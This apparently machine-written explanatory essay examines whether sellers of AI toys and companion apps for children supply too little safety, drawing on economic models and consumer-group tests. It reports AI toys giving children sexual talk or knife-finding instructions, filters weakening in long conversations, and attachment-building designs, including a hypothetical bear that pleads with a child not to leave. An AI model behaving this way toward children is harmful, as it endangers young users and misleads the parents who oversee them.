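# Why markets may underprovide safety when parents buy AI products their children use

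## What parents buy, who uses it, and what too little safety means

Conversational AI products for children are toys, apps and online services that use a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to talk with a child. Parents choose and pay for many of these products, while their children hold the conversations. This is a purchaser-user split, in which one person chooses or pays for a product and another uses it and bears its risks. Such splits are common elsewhere, as when employers buy ladders for workers or hospitals buy beds for patients. Parents who buy AI products face an added difficulty because the conversations take place after the sale, often out of their hearing, and no two are alike. The dispute is over whether sellers in such a market spend less on safety than well-informed families would pay for.

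### Toys, apps and companions

An AI toy is a physical toy that holds open-ended conversations through a language model, usually one that another company runs over the internet. Most are plush animals, dolls or small robots. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) describes the Miko 3, a robot for ages 5 to 10 that tells stories, gives lessons and can recognize faces if the family turns that feature on. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that publishes an annual toy safety report, has observed that toys for ages 3 to 12 run largely on the same technology as adult chatbots, which the chatbot companies themselves do not recommend for children (quoted in Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti*).

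Children's apps are games, stories and lessons for a phone or tablet. Many contain no chatbot, and critics have worried mostly about the data they collect and the ads they show. They belong with toys because here too the parent controls the device and the payment card while the child plays.

A companion platform, such as Character.AI or Replika, is an app or website whose chatbot people use for ongoing social or emotional conversation. A general chatbot that a parent subscribes to for schoolwork can serve the same purpose once a child starts confiding in it.

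### From the microphone to the speaker

Suppose a five-year-old asks a plush toy where the matches are. The toy company is responsible for the microphone and circuit board that pick up the question, whichever factory built them. A Wi-Fi chip sends the recording to a server, which the toy company typically rents from a cloud provider, and speech-recognition software turns it into text. The toy company's own software then adds instructions about the toy's character, the child's age and the subjects to avoid, and perhaps some memory of earlier chats. The language model uses all of this to compose a reply. The firm that trained the model is responsible for its general tendencies, such as how readily it refuses a dangerous request. A filter, run by either the model's supplier or the toy company, may screen both the child's words and the model's. Speech software then turns the reply into a voice,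 which the toy's speaker plays.

The guardrails consist of the instructions, the filters and the model's training. At least two firms supply these, so they share responsibility for whether the product tells a child where to find matches.

The American company Curio follows this pattern, selling plush toys for children aged 3 to 12. *AI toys monitor children with technology from Microsoft, OpenAI and Epic Games*, an article from the organizers of the Nuremberg toy fair, reports that Curio's toys send a child's requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud, where an OpenAI model composes the answers. OpenAI's role is uncertain, however. When NBC News tested five toys in late 2025, Curio refused to name its model and OpenAI denied that Curio was a customer, according to the NBC passages in the blog post *AI toys for kids* (2025). The article and OpenAI's denial could both be true, since Microsoft also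 sells access to OpenAI's models. Two other makers, FoloToy and Alilo, claimed to use OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI replied that it had banned FoloToy and had no contract with Alilo.

The supply chain can be longer than this. Pan reported in the *South China Morning Post* that FoloToy has worked with more than a dozen other toymakers to put language models into their products, so the company that sells a toy may have bought its entire conversational system from another firm. Model suppliers also know little about where their models are used. PIRG's researchers signed up as developers with five of them, and Futurism reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, while only Anthropic asked about the intended use. The toy company, cloud provider and model supplier may also be subject to different countries' laws, which TechRepublic's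 *AI Toys Reach Children Before Privacy and Safety Rules Catch Up* (2026) raises as a difficulty for families who buy across borders.

### Who chooses, pays, uses and sees

| Product | Who chooses | Who pays | Who uses it | Who can see the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | Parent, or a relative giving a present | The same adult, often with a monthly fee on top | Child, with siblings and friends nearby | The toy company and its suppliers; the parent, if the maker's app shows transcripts |
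| Children's app | Parent, often at the child's request | Parent, or advertisers if the app is free | Child | The developer; the parent mainly by looking at the screen |
| Companion platform, parent's subscription | Parent | Parent | Child or teenager | The platform; the parent if the account settings allow it |
| Companion platform, free account | Child or teenager | No one in the family | Child or teenager | The platform; the parent only if the child shows it or the platform offers a parental view |

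Toy companies advertise parents' ability to see their children's conversations with the toys. Curio told NPR that it encourages parents to monitor conversations in its app, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Curio also states that it keeps transcripts for 90 days and that parents can ask for earlier deletion. With these transcripts, parents can learn more than most do about their child's conversations with other people, but only if they read them.

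The last row of the table limits the argument, because on many companion platforms a child signs up free and the parent neither buys the product nor agrees to its use. The split here is between guardian and user. Since parents' willingness to pay does not influence the platform, a theory about what parents will pay for cannot explain how safe it is. A parent who knows about the site can still supervise its use or block it. Evidence from toys applies to free accounts only where it concerns something the two have in common, such as the difficulty of judging a chatbot from outside.

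### The size of the market

Sales figures for AI toys are rough. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, gives an estimate of 22 million AI-integrated toys sold worldwide in 2025, including 10 million educational ones. That total probably includes many toys that cannot hold an open-ended conversation. Miko, one of the better-known makers, claims sales of a little over 700,000 units, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* values AI toys at nearly $35 billion. That is about $1,600 for each of the 22 million toys, far above any ordinary price, so the two figures cannot describe one year's sales of the same toys. At $100 each, 22 million toys would bring in $2.2 billion.

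The blog post *AI Teddy Bears* compares eight toys from five makers. They cost between $70 and $183, and six come with a subscription of $4.90 to $15 a month. According to the post, Miko had 200 to 500 employees, while Curio and FoloToy had between two and ten each. China has over 1,500 AI toy companies, according to a PIRG figure cited in SAN's *Dangerous imported AI toys on the market this holiday season*. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) found that nearly half of parents have bought or considered an AI toy.

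In November 2026 a coalition that included Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, after finding nearly 30 on the UK site in late October. Little-known third-party vendors sold most of the toys, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026). By December 3 Amazon had removed children's AI toys from its US and Canadian sites, and on December 4 news came that eBay was removing them worldwide (Verghese, 2026, *Breaking News*). California and New York have also enacted temporary bans on certain chatbot toys, and Giella reports that the bans will take effect in January and February 2027. Nearly everything known about how these toys sell comes from the period when almost any vendor could list one.

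### What economists mean by too little

Past some point, another dollar spent on safety prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. The efficient safety level is at that point, where another dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's cost multiplied by its probability. If a seller spends *s* dollars per toy on safety and *H(s)* is the expected harm that remains, the total cost *s + H(s)* is lowest where *−H′(s) = 1*.

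Suppose a toy's expected harm in dollars is *H(s) = 36/(1 + s)*, where *s* is what the seller spends on safety. With no safety spending, expected harm is $36. Spending $5 reduces it to $6 and minimizes the total cost of harm and safety, at $11. But if the seller earns only 25 cents of extra revenue for each dollar of harm it prevents, it will stop at $2, because each further dollar of spending would bring in less than a dollar of revenue. Expected harm is then $12 and the total cost $14. Compared with spending $5, the seller saves $3 on safety while families bear $6 more in expected harm.

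The efficient level of safety leaves some harm in place, and guardrails have drawbacks beyond the money spent on them. Spichak reports that when a five-year-old told Gabbo, a Curio toy, "I love you," it replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." If a guardrail produced that answer, it made the exchange worse for the child.

A market failure occurs when voluntary buying and selling leaves room for a change that would make some people better off and no one worse off. One cause is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on someone outside the sale. The buyer's child is outside the sale, but a parent who counts harm to the child fully as her own takes it into account when she buys. The split between purchaser and user therefore creates an externality only to the extent that parents count less than the whole harm, and how much they count is a question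 of fact. A visiting friend is a clearer example, because the friend's parents had no part in buying the toy. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Giella that AI toys are recording devices, and that conversations around them may reach the toy company, the AI company and perhaps others.

Adverse selection is the process by which worse products drive out better ones because buyers cannot tell them apart. If parents cannot tell a toy with $5 worth of safety measures from one with none, they will pay the same for both, even though the safer toy costs more to make.

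Moral hazard is a seller's incentive to cut care that the buyer cannot see, including after the sale. The maker of an AI toy can change its instructions or switch its model remotely after a parent has bought it. According to *AI toys for kids*, FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's GPT-4o in November 2025, and within weeks its chief executive told NBC News that the company ran partly on GPT-5. The way a toy is paid for can strengthen the incentive to cut care. Witpaw, a $70 bear and the cheapest toy in *AI Teddy Bears*, has no subscription, so its maker must cover the cost of every conversation from a single payment or find the money elsewhere. A cheaper model would save the maker money each time a child speaks. *AI Teddy Bears* also suggests, as a guess, that the maker sells the data.

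How serious these problems are depends on what a buyer can check. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge before paying, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers cannot judge reliably even after use. They gave the example of an appendix operation, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. A single toy can have qualities of all three types. A parent sees its color in the shop and learns its battery life within a week, but what it says forty minutes into a conversation is a credence quality. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, the filters of two toys, one of them a $120 panda, grew less reliable as conversations continued.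 A short trial could therefore mislead a parent. Reading transcripts of past conversations gives a parent some guide to what the toy will say next, though a poor one if the child asks something new or the company has changed the model.

### Four kinds of harm

Unsuitable content, such as sexual talk or instructions for finding the kitchen knives, is the easiest harm to notice because it happens at a particular moment and appears in the transcript.

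Data exposure happens on a company's server, and the family may never hear of it. According to TechRepublic, WIRED reported in January 2026 that the toymaker Bondu had exposed more than 50,000 chat transcripts through a web portal. Scammers can also use voice recordings for impersonation, according to Brookings. These scams may happen long after the family has forgotten the toy.

Emotional dependence is harder to distinguish from a child's enjoyment of a good product. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, concluded from its testing that AI toys create attachment through deliberate design features. Those features may also be why the child likes the toy and the parent keeps paying for it. A parent who sees a contented child has little reason to suspect a problem until the child resists putting the toy away, or the company closes and the toy stops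 responding.

Fears about self-harm mainly concern companion platforms and older children. Self-harm is rare and irreversible, so a very small probability of it can account for much of the expected harm, and no family can learn the risk from its own experience in time to act on it.

### Three views

Some argue that the market fails because parents cannot see most of the safety they would be paying for and may not take all of the harm to the child into account, so sellers earn too little from making products safer. Defenders of the market reply that parents care a great deal about their children and that sellers with a reputation to lose will supply roughly the safety those parents want. A third group, including the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay, would keep each product off the market until its seller has shown that it is safe.

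## The view that sellers will supply too little safety

Suppose a mother knew everything a talking toy bear would ever say to her son, and cared about harm to him as much as harm to herself. She would buy the bear that suited him best, even though she would be paying for it and he would be using it. People who think this market provides too little safety therefore have to explain what stops real parents from buying this way.

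### Care within a family

The economist Gary Becker's *A Theory of Social Interactions* (1974) gave the classic argument for why the split between buyer and user could be harmless if the buyer cares about the user. The paper described a family whose "head" cares enough about the other members to share income with them. Because the head's satisfaction depends partly on theirs, the head considers how each decision affects them. In one example, a husband reads in bed at night only if the reading is worth more to him than the sleep his wife loses, so her lost sleep is not an externality, though it looks like one. Similarly, a parent who expects a toy to do $10 of harm to her child would treat it as costing $10 more.

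Becker went further with his "rotten kid" theorem, which concerns a family whose caring head gives money to everyone else (Bergstrom 2005, *The Rotten Kid Theorem*). Even a selfish member of such a family does best by raising the whole family's income, because the head will share the gain. If the theorem held for talking toys, even a selfish child would have a reason to report a toy that was bad for the family. But economists have since found that it depends on special assumptions, which families often do not meet. It also requires the child to know what is good for him, and a five-year-old may love a toy that harms him.

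Becker himself noted that parents who care about some particular thing their child does, such as studying, need a way to check on it, and he suggested that they use school grades. Parents have no similar measure for talking toys. An adult who pays for a chatbot and uses it herself notices some of its bad advice and can quickly cancel. When a child uses the product, only the parent can cancel, and she never learns about much of what the child hears.

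### What happened with landlords and tenants

Economists have measured a similar split in rented housing. A landlord chooses and pays for a home's insulation, while a tenant who pays for heating has higher bills if the insulation is poor. Gillingham, Harding and Rapson (2011), in *Split Incentives in Residential Energy Consumption*, examined a survey of about 20,900 California households. Homes whose owners lived in them and paid for the heating were about 20 percent more likely to have attic or ceiling insulation and about 13 percent more likely to have insulation in the outside walls, though the statistical evidence for walls was weaker. The comparison allowed for differences in climate, home size and residents' income.

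The waste was much smaller than these differences suggest. Gillingham and colleagues calculated, using generous assumptions, that renters with gas heating and cooling would save about 605 cubic feet of gas a year if landlords insulated as owner-occupiers do. That is just under 2 percent of average use, which was 32,572 cubic feet. Melvin (2018), in *The split incentives energy efficiency problem*, used a national survey from 2009 and found that landlords' underinvestment raised their tenants' energy bills by nearly 2 percent.

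If tenants could judge heating costs before signing a lease, they would pay more rent for a well-insulated home, and even a landlord who did not care about them could recover the cost of the insulation. Erica Myers (2013), in *Does Asymmetric Information in Residential Rental Markets Lead to an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, tested whether tenants can judge these costs. She studied the northeastern United States, where some rental homes heat with oil and others with gas, and the relative prices of the two fuels change. Rents reflected changes in heating costs when landlords paid for heating, but when tenants paid, she could not rule out that rents did not respond at all. In a later version, *Asymmetric Information in Residential Rental Markets* (2018), Myers concluded that tenants do not know the energy costs and spend more on energy as a result. Having landlords pay for insulation while tenants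 paid for heating did harm because tenants lacked this information.

The housing evidence supports the claim that a split between buyer and user, combined with ignorance, leads to underinvestment. It also suggests that the loss need not be large. Parents usually care more about their children than landlords do about their tenants, so the problem with toys could be milder still. However, tenants can see the damage in dollars on a monthly bill, while families have no similar measure of the harm from a leaked transcript or a child's growing dependence on a toy. Some of the harms people fear from chatbots are also rare and severe, unlike a slightly higher heating bill, so the 2 percent figure can't be used to estimate their size.

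### A model of care and sight

In the earlier numerical example, a seller earned 25 cents of extra revenue for each dollar of harm it prevented. A slightly richer model shows where such a fraction could come from. Let *s* be the level of safety, from 0 for a toy with no safety measures to 1 for a toy that does no harm. Safety costs the seller 25*s*² dollars per toy and leaves expected harm of 40(1 − *s*) dollars. Because *s* is squared, each equal increase in safety costs more than the one before. For example, paying people to test hundreds of long conversations costs much more than blocking a list of words.

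The total cost of safety and harm is 25*s*² + 40(1 − *s*). By the same rule as before, it is lowest where 50*s* = 40, so the efficient safety level is 0.8. At that level, the seller spends $16 on safety and $8 of expected harm remains, for a total of $24.

Two numbers describe the parent. The care weight is how heavily she counts a dollar of harm to her child when she buys, where 1 is full weight. The perceived share is the fraction of a real difference in safety that she can detect before buying. A parent with a care weight of 1 and a perceived share of 0.25 would pay only $10 more for a perfectly safe toy than for one with no safety measures, although the difference in safety is worth $40.

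In a competitive market, sellers add safety only as long as parents will pay for the addition. They stop where

50*s* = 40 × care weight × perceived share.

With a care weight of 1 and a perceived share of 0.25, the market settles at a safety level of 0.2. Sellers spend $1 on safety and leave $32 of expected harm, for a total of $33. A rival could offer the efficient toy, which would cost $15 more to make and spare each child $24 of expected harm. But parents would detect only $6 of that reduction, so they would not pay the extra $15 the rival would have to charge.

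| Care weight | Perceived share | Safety level | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | $16 | $8 | $24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | $4 | $24 | $28 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | $1 | $32 | $33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | $4 | $24 | $28 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | $16 | $8 | $24 |
| Any | 0 | 0 | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $25 | $0 | $25 |

Parents may well count harm to a child more heavily than the same harm to themselves. If they count it double but still detect only a quarter of the difference, safety rises to 0.4 and the total falls to $28, which is still $4 worse than for the efficient toy. They would have to count the harm four times as heavily to bring safety to 0.8. The weight they give to harm is multiplied by the share of the difference they detect, so if they detect nothing, extra worry has no effect, because parents who cannot tell two toys apart cannot reward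 the company that made the safer one.

Excessive worry does little damage here. Parents who see everything and count harm double push sellers to perfect safety, which costs only $1 more than the efficient level. This result depends on the cost figures, and it leaves out the drawbacks of guardrails for the child, such as a toy that responds to affection with a reminder about its guidelines.

The perceived share of 0.25 is an illustration. Spichak mentions in a JMIR article that many parents were keen to try the toys but did not know where to find reliable information on AI safety. This suggests that the share is below 1 but does not show how far below.

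### Why careful sellers may leave

Parents in this model can tell a little about how safe each toy is. By contrast, Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) covers the case where buyers know the average quality of products but cannot judge any single one. His main example was used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

Suppose a carefully made talking toy costs $60 to make and would be worth $80 to a parent who knew how it was made. A carelessly made one costs $40 and would be worth $45. The first creates $20 of value beyond its cost, and the second only $5. Since parents cannot tell them apart, both sell at the same price, and parents will pay at most the average value, which is $62.50 if half the toys are carefully made. At that price, sellers make $2.50 on each carefully made toy and $22.50 on each carelessly made one.

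If a fraction *q* of the toys are carefully made, parents will pay at most 45 + 35*q* dollars. Careful sellers need at least $60, so they leave once *q* falls below 3/7, or about 43 percent. Parents then expect only carelessly made toys and pay no more than $45.

A market that starts above 3/7 may not stay there, because careful sellers can stop being careful. Imagine that one of 100 equal-sized companies does so. It saves $20 on every toy it makes, while the average value of a toy in the market falls by 35 cents, a loss shared by all 100 companies. Akerlof likewise argued that in any market where buyers judge by averages, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to sell something worse.

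Trade can even disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners sell when the price is at least equal to their car's quality, and buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only cars with a quality below 1 are for sale. Their average quality is 0.5, so buyers will pay just 0.75. At that price, owners of cars with a quality above 0.75 won't sell, so the average falls to 0.375 and buyers will pay only about 0.56. No price leads to a sale, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

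A used car's quality is fixed by the time it reaches the market, but a toy company chooses how careful to be, so the share of carelessly made toys can grow quickly. Akerlof's sellers also know exactly what they are selling, while a company with a handful of employees and a rented language model may have little idea what its toy will say in an hour-long conversation. The argument still works because the company knows whether it paid anyone to find out.

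Parents may see some of the difference between a careful company's toy and a careless one's, but too little to pay for it. Being careful adds $20 to the cost of a toy and $35 to its value, so parents will cover the cost only if they detect at least 57 percent of the added value. If they detected only 25 percent, they would pay just $8.75 extra. A little information may therefore produce no extra safety when a company can choose only between being careful and being careless.

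Akerlof counted the loss of honest business as part of the cost of dishonesty, along with the losses of cheated customers. Something similar happened when Amazon removed children's AI toys from its US and Canadian sites, because any careful companies selling there lost those customers just as careless companies did. The cause was different, since Amazon acted after a campaign and families had not stopped buying. Akerlof also listed market responses to the problem, including guarantees and brand names, which defenders of the market rely on.

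### Which parents matter most to a seller

A seller can also choose the wrong level of quality even when buyers can see quality perfectly. Michael Spence showed in *The Bell Journal of Economics* in 1975 that a monopoly may do this because prices don't reflect how much its more committed customers value an improvement. The company focuses instead on the customers it is most likely to lose.

Suppose one company sells the only talking bear, which costs $40 to make. Fifty keen families would pay $90 for it and fifty hesitant families would pay $70. The company does best by charging $70 and selling to everyone, for a profit of $3,000. A better filter would add $4 to the cost of each bear. The keen families value the filter at $10 and the hesitant ones at $2. With the filter, the company could charge $72 and keep everyone, or charge $100 and keep only the keen families. Either way it would make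 $2,800, so it leaves the filter out, even though the filter would be worth $600 to the hundred families and cost $400 to provide.

The result reverses if the hesitant families are the ones who value the filter at $10. The company could then charge $80 and keep every customer. It would fit the filter even at a cost of $8 a bear, although the total cost would then exceed the families' total gain by $200. Some parents could easily hesitate to buy an AI toy because they worry about safety, so Spence's argument does not clearly favor the view that sellers supply too little safety.

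The argument also applies less well to a market with hundreds of small toy companies, where a parent can buy from a seller that suits her. But after the purchase, the child may want that particular bear and no other. The company then has something like a small monopoly over each family, and parents who are about to cancel the subscription influence its decisions more than parents who would never consider cancelling.

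### Why a careful rival may not warn parents

A careful toy company may not tell poorly informed parents what its competitors' toys do, although this could win it those competitors' customers. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why companies sometimes withhold such information even when advertising is free.

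Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests who don't think ahead spend another $20 on extras such as parking and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival chain called Transparent charges $100 with the extras included and tells everyone about Hilton's charges. A guest who hears this can still book at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, an inconvenience equivalent to losing $10. Her total of $90 is less than Transparent's price, so she stays with Hilton. Transparent has taught Hilton's guests to save money but has gained no customers, which Gabaix and Laibson call the "curse of debiasing."

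In their model, companies can keep hiding the charges when the share of unaware customers is greater than the cost of avoiding the extras divided by the price of the extras. In the hotel example, that threshold is $10 divided by $20, or one half. If every customer were aware and rational, hiding would fail, because customers would assume the worst about any price a company hid.

A toy's monthly subscription fits this theory fairly closely if parents compare only the price on the box. Hidden danger fits less well. Hilton's surprise charges move money from guests to the hotel, and competition returns some of it through cheaper rooms, but when a toy harms a child, the family can lose far more than the company saved by making the toy less safe.

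If the careful and careless toys from before each sell for what they cost to make, a parent who learns the truth gains $20 by buying the careful toy for $60 and only $5 by buying the careless one for $40, so the careful company wins a customer by warning her. But if she could make the careless toy equally safe by letting her son use it only while she is in the room, which she regards as $10 worth of trouble, she would gain $30 by buying that one. The careful company would then have paid for an advertisement that helped its competitor.

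The curse of debiasing is therefore most likely where parents can easily protect a child at home. They can sit with a child who is talking to a toy, but they cannot secure the company's server, so a careful company's silence about data breaches needs another explanation. Gabaix and Laibson suggest that a warning may drive customers out of the market altogether. They imagine a customer who doesn't realize that the ink for a $50 printer will cost at least ten times as much as the printer. A competitor who explains this may persuade him not to buy any printer. A toy company that advertised the dangers of talking toys might likewise persuade parents to buy wooden blocks instead.

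A parent may also doubt what one toy company says about another. Gabaix and Laibson expect independent publications such as *Consumer Reports* to help, though they warn that such nonprofits may lack money.

### Earning money from attachment

Besides spending too little on safety, a seller may earn money from features that make a toy less safe. If a child is attached to a talking bear, the parents are more likely to keep paying for its subscription. Common Sense Media found attachment-building features when it tested Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable". The tests do not show how much the companies earn from attachment.

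Parents may see the same attachment as a sign of quality. Franz and Linn, in *AI Under 6*, quote a parent who tested a Curio toy called Grok and reported that the son "hasn't stopped talking" to it and already called it his friend. The parent thought this was "so cool." Parents also get relief from a toy that entertains their children tirelessly, as the Hastings Center's *AI Toy Story* mentions. A parent can value that relief and still give full weight to any harm to her child, but she experiences the relief directly and may never learn of the harm.

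Suppose a company makes its toy bear plead with the child not to leave. The pleading adds $6 of profit per toy from renewed subscriptions and $10 of expected harm. A parent who can detect a quarter of the harm will pay $2.50 less for the bear, so the company still makes $3.50 more per toy. Even if the renewed subscriptions are worth the full $6 to someone, the feature does $4 more harm than good. Parents who saw all of the harm would pay $10 less, and the company would drop the feature.

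A company has the strongest incentive to keep children engaged when it earns money from advertising or subscriptions. A children's app that shows advertisements can earn more from each extra minute on the screen. A company that charges a flat monthly fee wants the child attached enough for the parents to renew, but it has no reason to want long conversations, because each one costs it money. The maker of an AI teddy bear sold for a one-time price saves money if the child soon loses interest.

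### Cuts after the sale and harm to other people

Moral hazard continues after the sale because the maker can change an AI toy remotely. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality When Buyers Do Not Know the Sellers' Cost?* builds on an older model in which a company delivers the high quality it promised only if the price is above its average cost, because otherwise it has no profits to lose. How much the risk of losing profits deters toy companies from skimping on safety depends on what parents eventually find out.

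A company might charge $10 a month for a toy's subscription. The model and filters it promised cost $7 a month per child, and a cheaper setup would cost $4. If parents notice no difference, switching would double the company's monthly profit per child from $3 to $6.

Sellers face the same temptation with data. Brookings points out that parents may not know how a company stores, analyzes or reuses a child's recordings. The company can save money on security or find new uses for old recordings without changing how the toy works.

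Other people bear some of the harm. According to Brookings, PIRG tested four devices and found that one kept recording for ten seconds after the speaker stopped and another recorded all the time. Devices like these may also record visiting friends. Suppose visitors in the safety model face $10 of expected harm from a toy with no safety measures, in addition to the child's $40. Perfect safety is now efficient, at a total cost of $25. If parents can fully observe safety but count only the harm to their own child, sellers will still stop at a safety level of 0.8, where safety costs $16 and $10 of harm remains, for a total of $26. The loss is only $1 because protecting the child also protects visitors. If parents detect only a quarter of the reduction in harm to their child, the total rises to $41 and the loss to $16.

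Rented housing again offers a measured comparison. In this case, landlords pay for the heating, so tenants have no reason to use less. Georgia Tech describes a study by the economist Brewer that put the waste in the United States at over $800 million a year. About $246 million of that was the cost of carbon emissions, which falls mostly on other people, so even a perfect bargain between landlords and tenants could ignore it.

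### The assumptions behind the result

Most of the argument depends on parents seeing only part of the difference in safety between toys. If they saw all of it and gave it full weight, the safety model would predict the efficient level of safety, however many people stood between the buyer and the user. Akerlof's careful sellers could also sell their toys, since parents would pay up to $80 for a toy that cost $60 to supply.

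The split between purchaser and user accounts for only part of the shortfall, because adults cannot fully judge even the chatbots they use themselves. Suppose an adult buying a chatbot for herself detects half of the difference in safety, and a parent buying for a child detects a quarter. With full care and the same costs, the adult's product would reach a safety level of 0.4, at a total cost of $28, and the child's would reach 0.2, at a total cost of $33. Of the $9 lost on the child's product, $4 comes from the general difficulty of judging a chatbot and $5 from the split. Better evidence about what parents and adult users notice could change these two amounts substantially.

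The safety model also assumes that parents' willingness to pay is the seller's only reason to be careful. A company that expects to lose future sales, pay damages or answer to a regulator has other reasons, and these could make up for some or all of what parents miss.

The size of the loss depends on how much it costs sellers to prevent harm. If safety were ten times as expensive, at 250*s*² dollars, the efficient level would be only 0.08. If parents detected a quarter of the difference, sellers would choose 0.02. Sellers would still supply a quarter of the efficient amount, but the loss would shrink from $9 to 90 cents per toy. A large gap in behavior can therefore produce a small loss, as it did with landlords' insulation.

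Making safety cheap does not by itself solve the problem. A toy company may get useful guardrails as part of the language model it rents. If a careful toy cost $44 to make instead of $60, the careful companies in the Akerlof example could always cover their costs, because parents would pay up to $45 even for a toy they expected to come from a careless company. But each company could still save $4 a toy by switching off a filter, and its customers would not know.

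## The view that parents' care and sellers' reputations are enough

A toy company that quietly switches off a filter saves money only until its customers find out. Defenders of the market think customers usually will, because parents care a great deal about their children and many organizations offer to monitor products on parents' behalf.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this case during the 2025 holiday season, shortly after FoloToy withdrew its Kumma bear over sexual conversations that PIRG had reported. It accepted that companies can build toys that encourage obsessive play or push subscription add-ons, and that young children cannot understand what data the toys collect. But it regarded these as design choices, which parents and independent experts can judge better than lawmakers. Groups such as PIRG and Fairplay test and criticize the toys, and companies that worry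 about their reputations have a reason to respond. Parents can also consult Common Sense Media's age-based reviews, and the Cato Institute thought that independent labs and ratings like those for video games could also help them judge AI toys. It argued that families had coped with talking dolls, Tamagotchis and smart speakers, while strict federal rules would slow innovation and lock in today's views of childhood. However, Fairplay, one of the watchdogs it relies on, advised parents to buy no AI toys at all that season.

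The Civil Justice Association of California made a narrower argument against SB 867, the state's toy bill. The version that a state Senate committee considered in April 2026 proposed to ban the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots until 2031. According to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Toys* (2026), the association objected that the bill's definition of a toy could cover many other products and that its unclear standards would invite lawsuits. The committee also listed the California Retailers Association as an opponent but didn't give its reasons. A more carefully drafted ban could meet the Civil Justice Association's objections, so they do little to support the claim that parents' care and sellers' concern for their reputations already lead the market to supply enough safety.

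### What parents will pay to protect a child

Economists measure how much people care about a small risk by how much they would pay to reduce it. If each of 10,000 people would pay $900 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this $9 million the value per statistical life.

Raich, Baxter and colleagues (2018), in *Valuing Reductions in Fatal Risks to Children*, reviewed studies that compared how much people value such reductions for children and for adults. The only one with a representative national sample of Americans was a 2010 study by James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger, who surveyed 2,018 adults, including 967 parents of children aged 2 to 18. They asked what people would pay for food with safer pesticide levels that reduced the risk of a fatal illness by 1 or 2 in 10,000 a year. The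 answers implied that preventing one death was worth $12 million to $15 million for a child and $6 million to $10 million for an adult. Parents would pay 1.8 times as much to protect their child as to protect themselves. Respondents would also pay nearly twice as much for twice the reduction in risk, which suggests that they understood the question.

In the best studies in Raich and colleagues' review, the ratio of a child's value to an adult's ranged from 1.2 to 3.0. The lowest ratio, from a survey of parents in Milan, was not statistically different from 1. Hammitt co-wrote the review and two of the four publications it relied on most, so counting the studies overstates how independent the evidence is.

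Surveys like these ask about imaginary purchases. In *Valuing Reduced Risks to Children*, Jenkins, Owens and Wiggins (2001) studied the actual market for bicycle helmets and found the opposite pattern. Their estimates ranged from $1.1 million to $4.0 million, and those for adults were always the highest. But they assumed that every helmet lasts four years, and Raich and colleagues note that the result reverses if children's helmets last two years and adults' helmets last eight.

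Later in 2001 the three economists returned to the question with a telephone survey of 950 parents of young cyclists and 448 adult cyclists. Their working paper, in the EPA's *Economic Valuation of Mortality Risk Reduction* (2001), reports that parents paid an average of $25.49 for a child's helmet and expected it to last about three years, while adults paid $36.61 for their own and expected it to last six and a half. Ignoring interest, that is about $8.40 a year for the child and $5.60 for the adult. Among people who had bought helmets, the paper's estimates were $1.9 million for a child and $1.1 million for an adult. About 89 percent of the parents had bought a helmet for their child, but only half of the adults had bought one for themselves.

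The helmet evidence now leans toward the view that parents spend more to protect their children, but a safe helmet is unusually easy to choose. Every helmet made for the US market since March 1999 has had to meet a federal safety standard, and the economists thought manufacturers were unlikely to go far beyond it, so most parents could buy a cheap helmet without giving up much protection. Their purchases show how parents spend when a regulator has already checked the product, and a parent choosing a talking bear can't rely on such a check.

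Parents can also care more about a child's health than their own and still put the child at risk. In the same EPA volume, Mark Agee and Thomas Crocker estimated that parents who smoked around their young child valued the child's health about twice as highly as their own.

Even people on the same side of the regulatory debate disagree about the strength of this evidence. The Toy Association, which represents toy companies, has said it would be no surprise if parents valued their own child's life more highly. But an article from the Cato Institute called the studies a very slim basis for changing how regulators count benefits, partly because half of the samples came from Italy and France. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. The CPSC withdrew it on February 24, 2026, and gave legal, analytical and policy reasons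 in its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life*.

The size of the ratio matters to the market view because extra care could make up for what parents fail to see. In the earlier safety model, sellers provide the efficient level of safety when the care weight multiplied by the share of a safety difference that parents perceive equals 1. Parents would need to detect 56 percent of the difference with a care weight of 1.8, a third with a weight of 3.0, and 83 percent with a weight of 1.2.

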